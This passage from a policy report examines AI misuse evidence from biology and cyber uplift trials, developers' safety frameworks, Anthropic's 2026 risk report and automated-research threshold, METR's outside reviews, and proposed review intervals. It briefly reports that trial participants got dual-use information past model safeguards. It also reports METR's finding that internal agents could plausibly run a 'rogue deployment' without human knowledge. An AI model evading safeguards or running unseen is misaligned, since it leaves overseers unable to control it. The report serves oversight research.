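Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The trial had too few successes to support strong conclusions, and two more in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

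Other results from the trial favour the models slightly. People who used them got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the upper end of this range is fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because a 2.62-fold gain on a success rate of 6.6 percent would leave more than four in five people failing. The trial also gave participants an equipped laboratory, which an attacker would need to find.

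Trials of computer-based work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They estimate that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Accuracy with AI was still modest, at over 17 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the internet-only group.

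The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the two could be compared, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. If that is still true of current models, the medium rating for accessibility is too low.

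The two trials seem to show that AI helps with planning but cannot replace practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates this explanation by re-examining the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. One task was to choose pieces of DNA and join them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

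About 41 percent of the people who had a chance of succeeding at the practical step therefore did so. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people had started correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. The task was also only one of the three they had to complete. Still, some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill came from bad advice, which a better model can correct.

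*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the people without AI kept human cells growing to the required standard, which the organizers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence. A medium rating for ease of misuse still seems right at the end of 2026, although it could rise to high even if people's manual skills stay the same.

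Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognize a bad answer. They recommend reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. Uplift can also differ between models of the same generation. According to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), one controlled trial measured an uplift of 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4.

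The choice of comparison can determine what a trial shows about an AI model's risks. In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Some used Beam, a model that the company Reflection was about to release, and others used an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support this conclusion because it was very small and had no group working without an AI model.

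With more participants, the Beam trial could have shown whether the new model added to the help people could already get. This is a fair question about a single release, but small improvements can add up over several releases, so trials should also keep a group that has only the internet.

Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and developers have replaced the models in it several times since. Running an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model is impractical. A faster approach is to test new models on the steps where older ones misled people, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, and to repeat the full trial when the answers have improved a lot.

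### Evidence on cyberattacks

Software can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, so testing a model alone provides better evidence about misuse in cybersecurity than in biology. The AI Security Institute found that in 2023 models could complete only cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

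There is less evidence on people who use these models. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which 157 participants of varying skill attempted a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had AI tools. RAND reports limited evidence of uplift in at least part of the trial. The models it names, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are all closed and older than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the result is a weak guide to what a group could do with an open-weight model now.

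Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal gave up about a sixth of the improvement. A model that understands software well can presumably work out a good deal about attacking it without being taught. The removal shows that a developer will accept a lower score for safety, but the drop is too small to change any of the ratings in the table.

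Users may also be able to reverse the exclusion of dangerous training data. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment with Evo 2, a genetic model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Someone could try the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, using the large amount of public material on hacking.

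### Control before and after release

A model's weights are information, and a copy works as well as the original. Producing the weights is much harder than copying them because it takes large numbers of specialized chips. Only a few companies can train a leading model, which gives governments a bottleneck to regulate until the weights are public. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) includes chips, data and talent among the inputs that policymakers could target, and gives the example of the US government's October 2022 restrictions on exports of AI chips to China. Those restrictions did not stop a Chinese company from producing the leading open-weight model of late 2026.

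Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the ability measured and the date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the lag in cyber abilities was six to seven months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later, so the lag may be shorter now.

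The rating for a closed model is therefore temporary. Suppose that by mid-2027 an open-weight model gives as much help with biology as today's best closed models. Accessibility would rise to high, which would bring the average for misuse risk to 2.5 and the overall rating to high, even if the other ratings stayed the same. Governability would fall to low. The lag in biology may be longer than these estimates suggest, but anyone who relies on a closed model's safeguards should treat them as a way to gain time.

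Governability also falls abruptly when a developer publishes a model's weights. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could still have tested it further, removed more data or kept the weights private, but afterwards it could only give advice. Under Tucker's procedure, a released model with a high misuse risk would get mainly codes of conduct and training, while the same model would qualify for binding rules before release. Assessors should therefore rate an open-weight model while the result can still affect the decision to release it.

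Even then, a restriction may do more harm than good. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability only if other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be narrow. A closed model's help with biology meets these conditions fairly well. Few honest users need detailed advice on making a virus more contagious, and a developer can exempt researchers it has vetted. Screening by DNA suppliers provides a second safeguard.

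Cyber abilities fit the conditions less well. Defenders and attackers use the same skills to find weaknesses in networks, so removing those skills makes the model worse for defenders too. There is also no equivalent of a DNA supplier between a hacker and the target. Giving defenders more time may be more useful here than weakening the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so defenders had twelve days to use it before anyone could download it. A longer interval would let software companies find and repair more of their own flaws first.

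### Extending research rules to AI

Since developers have the most control before release, some scholars have looked to the rules on dual use research of concern (DURC), under which reviewers examine a project before it begins. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) adapted each of the seven effects that define DURC to language models. For example, "disrupting immunity" became outpacing defences such as watermarks and fact-checking, and "altering the host range" became lowering costs so that more kinds of people could misuse a model. They concluded that research on powerful generative AI should count as DURC but not be prohibited, and they recommended standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent red-teaming and publication of the results.

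The tests were a good idea, and developers now run many of them. The classification was less useful. The seven effects pick out a small share of biology experiments, but almost any capable language model would meet several of the versions rewritten for AI, so the classification cannot help reviewers decide where to look. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also valued the label for its symbolic and political effect, but symbolic value is a poor reason to make every AI laboratory go through a review.

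Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, make a much narrower proposal, which applies to new data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous pathogens. They divide biological data into five levels:

| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything else, which is the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
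| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed and logged |
| 2 | Host range, stability and similar traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Only for people with verified identities |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence and resistance in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than any known natural form | Screening in advance |

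At the top two levels, researchers would bring their programs to a secure computing centre and take away only results that had passed a check. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review them regularly. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize DURC policies for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", and want rules so specific that two laboratories with the same data would classify it the same way. Scientists would get a decision by a fixed deadline and could appeal it. The board would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

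There is some evidence that restricting detailed viral data would work. Models whose developers left out viral data do worse on tasks that involve viruses. The experiment with Evo 2 also supports the proposal, because the researchers needed viral data to restore the missing ability. But the proposal does not cover data that is already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will spread. If ordinary sequences turn out to be enough, restricting the more detailed data would burden researchers and prevent little harm.

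The most common objection to treating AI as DURC is that it is general-purpose. A reviewer can ask what a bird flu experiment is for, but nobody can list all the uses of a chatbot, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit that this makes its benefits hard to weigh. The objection is strong against classifying whole models but weak against a rule for particular data or a test of a particular ability. The data rule has a gap, though, because a general-purpose model can learn a lot about biology from textbooks and about hacking from ordinary code. Neither case in the table would change much under that rule.

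A second objection is that most AI development is private. American DURC policy works mainly through conditions on federal grants, and the leading AI developers do not depend on grants. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and want Congress to make their rules binding on all scientists, with NIH issuing an initial version for its own grantees if Congress is slow. That fallback would be worth having for pathogen data, since it would reach many of the university laboratories that produce it, but a grant condition on AI models would miss nearly all of the important ones. Extending DURC to those models would require a new law, and legislators writing one might as well design it for AI.

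The hardest objection to answer is that a model can change after its release. A biosafety committee that approves an experiment knows roughly what the laboratory will do, and can stop the work if the virus behaves unexpectedly. Users can train an open-weight model further or connect it to databases, laboratory equipment and other software. Chan and colleagues warn that such tools can make a system more capable than the model alone and bypass some of the model's restrictions, and they recommend testing the whole system instead of only the model. The developer of a closed model can repeat those tests and withdraw access if the results are bad. Governments and researchers can also keep testing an open-weight model, but if the results are bad, they can only warn people and prepare defences.

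## Reviews that AI developers and regulators now carry out

The developers of the leading closed models already repeat their tests as the models change, mostly under rules they wrote. In a *safety framework*, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds when they appear. Each framework sets *capability thresholds*, levels of measured ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or make a new decision. Governments have begun turning parts of these frameworks into legal duties, but developers still write most of the details.

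### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to make new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid. The third covers AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the work of the companies that rely on them, with catastrophic results later. The fourth covers AI that automates research, though Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research.

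Anthropic considers the fourth threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, its effective computing power grows ninefold (3 × 3). At double that rate, it would make two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

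OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" threshold, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that could open new routes. The framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI said it was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

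Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and a domain that combines misaligned AI with automated research. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some of these domains.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
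| What starts an assessment | A schedule, the release of a significantly more capable model, or a significantly riskier internal model | A new frontier model, or a change that could make one much more capable | A new frontier model, or early-warning tests |
| Reports due | Every three to six months | No fixed interval; with major releases | No fixed interval; with major releases |
| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
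| How the framework changes | The same two officers propose changes and the board approves them | The safety group recommends changes and company leaders decide | The company revises it; four versions from May 2024 to April 2026 |

Only Anthropic has promised public reports on a schedule. It also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. But the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when its staff start using the model. Each scheduled report can leave out anything from the 30 days before publication. If staff began using a new model just after that cut-off, and the company did not judge it significantly riskier, about seven months could pass before the public saw an assessment of it.

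All three companies make the final decision themselves. Anthropic has the most internal checks. At least 200 employees see each risk report unredacted, and the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if its argument depends heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous. The trust can also demand an outside review. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomes the tracked levels but finds the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

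### Deadlines and thresholds that moved

In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that frequent testing had taken time its teams could have spent improving their methods (Anthropic, 2026). This is a reasonable concern, because a rushed test can underestimate what a model can do, but doubling the interval was a large response to a trivial delay. Other companies have had longer delays. Google, for example, released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card with safety results.

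Anthropic has changed its thresholds more often than its deadlines. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by early July. Two of those revisions changed the definition of automated AI research. In April the company clarified that it meant doubling the rate of overall progress, not doubling its researchers' productivity, which is much easier. In July it excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress continues at its old pace.

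A company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the July change, though. It wants the threshold to detect self-reinforcing progress, and steady progress is not evidence of that. The company also publishes each version with the changes marked, so outsiders can judge them, but they cannot hold it to the earlier wording.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have weakened too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unless its competitors do. OpenAI had loosened its policy a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had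 previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but said it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. That could well happen. But if every company may go ahead because another has, no threshold will stop any of them, and crossing one mainly means writing a report. Anthropic still commits to delay in two narrow cases. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and the other requires strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk.

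### What the law requires

European and American law now sets some minimum intervals. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The safety chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The duties themselves are binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach them.

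California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law or code | What someone must review or report | Trigger | Deadline or interval |
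|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk | The model reaches the computing threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Without delay, and within two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Commission reviews the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Schedule | Once a year |
| EU AI Act | Commission evaluates the whole Act | Schedule | By 2 August 2029, then every four years |
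| EU code, safety chapter | Developer assesses its own framework | Schedule, or reason to think the framework is inadequate or staff are not following it | Every 12 months, or sooner |
| EU code, safety chapter | Developer sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office | Release in the EU | Before release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| EU code, safety chapter | Developer updates that report | Schedule for its most capable models, or a development that undermines the case for safety | At least every six months, with exceptions |
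| EU code, safety chapter | Developer reports a serious incident | Learning of the incident | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Developer reviews its framework | Schedule | At least once a year; it must publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| California SB 53 | Developer publishes a transparency report | A new or substantially modified frontier model | By the time of release |
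| California SB 53 | Developer sends the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| California SB 53 | Developer reports a critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer reviews its framework | Schedule | At least once a year |
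| New York RAISE Act | Developer reports a safety incident | Learning of the incident | 72 hours |

The EU code sets the firmest review interval for individual models, but developers can skip the six-month report update if the model has not changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month. The first exception is hard to defend because, as the uplift trials suggested, people can learn to get more out of the same model, and new tools can extend its abilities. The code also calls for an update whenever developers have reason to doubt the report's conclusions, but this does not help if nobody has checked whether those conclusions still hold.

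The code also does not require reports on models that a developer never releases in Europe. California's quarterly summaries partly fill this gap, since they cover models that a company uses only internally. The summaries go to the state's emergency services office and are not public.

Europe reviews the rules themselves on a slower schedule. The Commission must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but the Act sets no separate date for revisiting the 10²⁵ figure, which the Commission can change at any time. The figure could therefore stay the same until the evaluation due in 2029.

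The laws have affected what companies assess. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, and said it would deal with the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, included risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". The EU code requires every signatory, including OpenAI, to assess the risk of manipulation.

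On most other points, California law only requires companies to follow rules they set for themselves. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it can lawfully weaken the framework first if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The law therefore penalizes secret or careless departures but does little to stop a company from openly accepting more risk.

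### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. It was on time, less than six months after the policy requiring it took effect. The 30 days between the 15 July cut-off and publication were the most allowed under a rule Anthropic had added to the policy a week before the cut-off.

The report covered Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low". The report describes the company's review process before internal deployment, but staff had been using Model 2 before the public knew about it, so outsiders could not have known whether the company's assessment of the model was any good.

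The report also disclosed a serious lapse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) states that the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often poorly. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation.

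Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62 others. The search therefore found little sign that anyone exploited the lapse, though this conclusion depends on how well the model searched.

Anthropic had published its February report while the filters were still off. Someone who reviews a safeguard on paper can miss a failure like this, because the design itself was fine. But the company's policy requires each report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has promised, so the public learned something that a company might otherwise have preferred to keep private.

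### How fast is "not yet by a factor of 2"?

The dispute that followed was about automated research. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in a private version that METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

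The figure of 1.97 is technically less than 2, but someone who read only the public version would probably have assumed a comfortable margin, and the private version shows that Anthropic did not think it had one. The company should have published its doubt along with its conclusion, because the doubt was more useful to anyone trying to prepare.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. METR had criticized this part of Anthropic's reporting once before, in May, when it found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small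 sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

METR published its own measurements on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's evaluators internal data and interviews with staff between 12 August and 29 October. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

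Outsiders can check only part of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in the scores. Brinsa explains that the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The published numbers are good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that its pace doubled.

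Anthropic's models improved rather slowly before late 2025, so using that period as the baseline could make the later increase look larger than it was. The company's policy instead calls for a comparison with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

METR also estimated how much of the increase came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. METR called this estimate subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

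Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also estimates how much more research labour it would take to double progress. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, the effective amount of labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times, in a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally. Accounting for good ideas becoming harder to find raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

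In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This closely matches Cotra's figure, but the match proves little because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and a modest change in Cotra's assumptions would change the answer a good deal. The calculation is more useful for showing how demanding the threshold is, since AI may already be doing most of the work by the time overall progress has doubled.

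### The threshold is met

Anthropic announced its change of position in investor filings while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It said in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It said in a second amendment, on 10 November, that it had determined the threshold was met. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

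In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because it applies if Anthropic either observes or expects double the rate of progress.

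The difference could affect when an outside review is required. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits information that readers need. A model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold for automated research. On a literal reading, a company that expects to cross the threshold with its next model does not yet have a highly capable model, and could put off the review. That would defeat the purpose of a forward-looking threshold. Anthropic could settle the matter by saying that the review applies to its next report, due by mid-February 2027.

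METR's influence on the determination is hard to judge. Anthropic published its first amendment three days before METR's findings came out, but by then METR had been working with Anthropic's staff for almost three months. The filings themselves may also have mattered, because a company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. Anthropic decided that the threshold had been met almost four months after the date of the models that METR thought had plausibly crossed it.

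### How far outsiders can check

METR acted as an outside reviewer should when it contradicted Anthropic on an important point, and Anthropic let it publish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader study earlier in the year, in which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents in use inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which they ran without human knowledge. Nobody could have reached that conclusion from public model cards, because it depended on models and monitoring practices that the public could not see.

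But METR depended on Anthropic's permission throughout. The company could refuse requests for information and redact anything not already public. It had even more control over an earlier, smaller review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but reviewers who want to be invited back still have a reason to soften their criticism.

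The reviews were also slow. METR published its review of the misalignment section 67 days after the August report, and its review of the automated research section after 83 days. Anthropic's policy calls for comments within 30 days when an outside review is compulsory. METR might have met that deadline if it had only read the report, but its most valuable findings came from interviews and data it could not have worked through in a month. A short deadline would suit a first opinion on whether the company's argument is sound, and the longer investigation could follow.

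The redactions are the most difficult problem. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. This is a good reason for secrecy if rapid progress is itself the danger, but the secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially. METR could tell readers where the redactions affected its conclusions, but admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

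In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. That would let someone with public authority see the evidence without publishing it. Another remedy is a second reviewer. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If two groups examined the same confidential data separately and reached similar conclusions, readers would have much better grounds for trusting those conclusions. This works only if the groups do not agree on their answer beforehand and the company does not choose both groups.

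### Bills on outside testing and the power to block a model

All of METR's work at Anthropic was voluntary. Several proposals would make outside testing compulsory for frontier models, but they differ on who would do it and what the government would have to prove to stop a model.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system until they had taken part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, is less strict. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

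Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on a bill called the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, before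 he published the November plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

There are good arguments for making the government go to court to block a model. An official who could block one at will might punish a company for its politics, or might be too cautious and deprive people of something useful. A judge would at least make the government produce evidence.

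The word "imminent" in the leaked draft's standard is the problem. In METR's view, Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold in July, while the risk of catastrophe from its models was still low. A court applying the draft's standard would have had no reason to intervene, even though the threshold is meant to provide this kind of early warning. The government would also have to prove its case while the company held most of the evidence. A standard based on substantial risk would work better, especially if a first order lasted only a few weeks and the government had to justify any extension to a judge.

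The arguments for and against licensing evaluators are more evenly balanced. If developers can hire anyone they like, they may choose lenient evaluators. But few organizations have METR's experience, and a slow licensing system could leave too few people to do the work. Congress could start with conflict-of-interest rules like those in Anthropic's policy, which bars the company's reviewers from having a financial stake in it or close personal ties to its staff.

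Sacks's objection applies to some parts of Amodei's plan more than others. Compulsory assessments and licensed evaluators could favour established firms, as DNA screening rules might, but exempting companies below a revenue threshold, as California does, would remove much of that advantage. The waiting period, however, would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, whose leaders called for a slowdown.

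Anthropic said the wording on state laws in its leaked draft was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The timing of any such clause needs as much care as the wording. If Congress overrode SB 53 before federal evaluators had started work, California would lose its quarterly summaries on internal models, with nothing yet in place to replace them.

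## Setting the interval and triggers for AI reviews

Working out a review interval for AI, rather than copying one from another law, requires knowing how fast the technology changes and how long a review takes. Published measurements of both exist.

### How fast an assessment goes stale

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model would complete successfully half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks that skilled people have also attempted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works.

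If a measure like this doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over *T* months. When *d* is 4, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months, 8 in a year and 4,096 in four years, which is the review interval in the American policy on pathogen research.

Reviewers can't use all of the time this seems to allow, because their evidence ages while they work. If they start a review every *T* months and each takes *L* months, people rely on one set of results until the next arrives. By then the evidence is *T + L* months old. If growth up to a factor of *k* is tolerable, the interval must satisfy

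T ≤ d × log₂(k) − L

With *d* = 4, *k* = 4 and *L* = 3, the limit is 4 × 2 − 3, or five months. On these assumptions the six-month updates in the EU code are slightly too slow.

Three months is realistic for a thorough outside review. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

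The doubling time is harder to settle. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of period makes a large difference:

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 48 months | Longest interval if k = 4 and L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (2.9 months) | 4.1 times | 17 times | 87,000 times | 2.8 months |
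| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 4,096 times | 5 months |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 2,300 times | 5.6 months |
| 196 days (6.4 months) | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 175 times | 9.9 months |

At the fastest rate, the limit is shorter than the review, so evaluators would have to start each review before finishing the last. Shortening the review to one month would raise the limit to 4.8 months.

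These doubling times measure progress across successive models. An unchanged model improves more slowly, through better prompts and tools, so the limit is conservative when an assessment covers a single model. The limit fits better when the assessment covers a developer's best models, or what AI can do in general.

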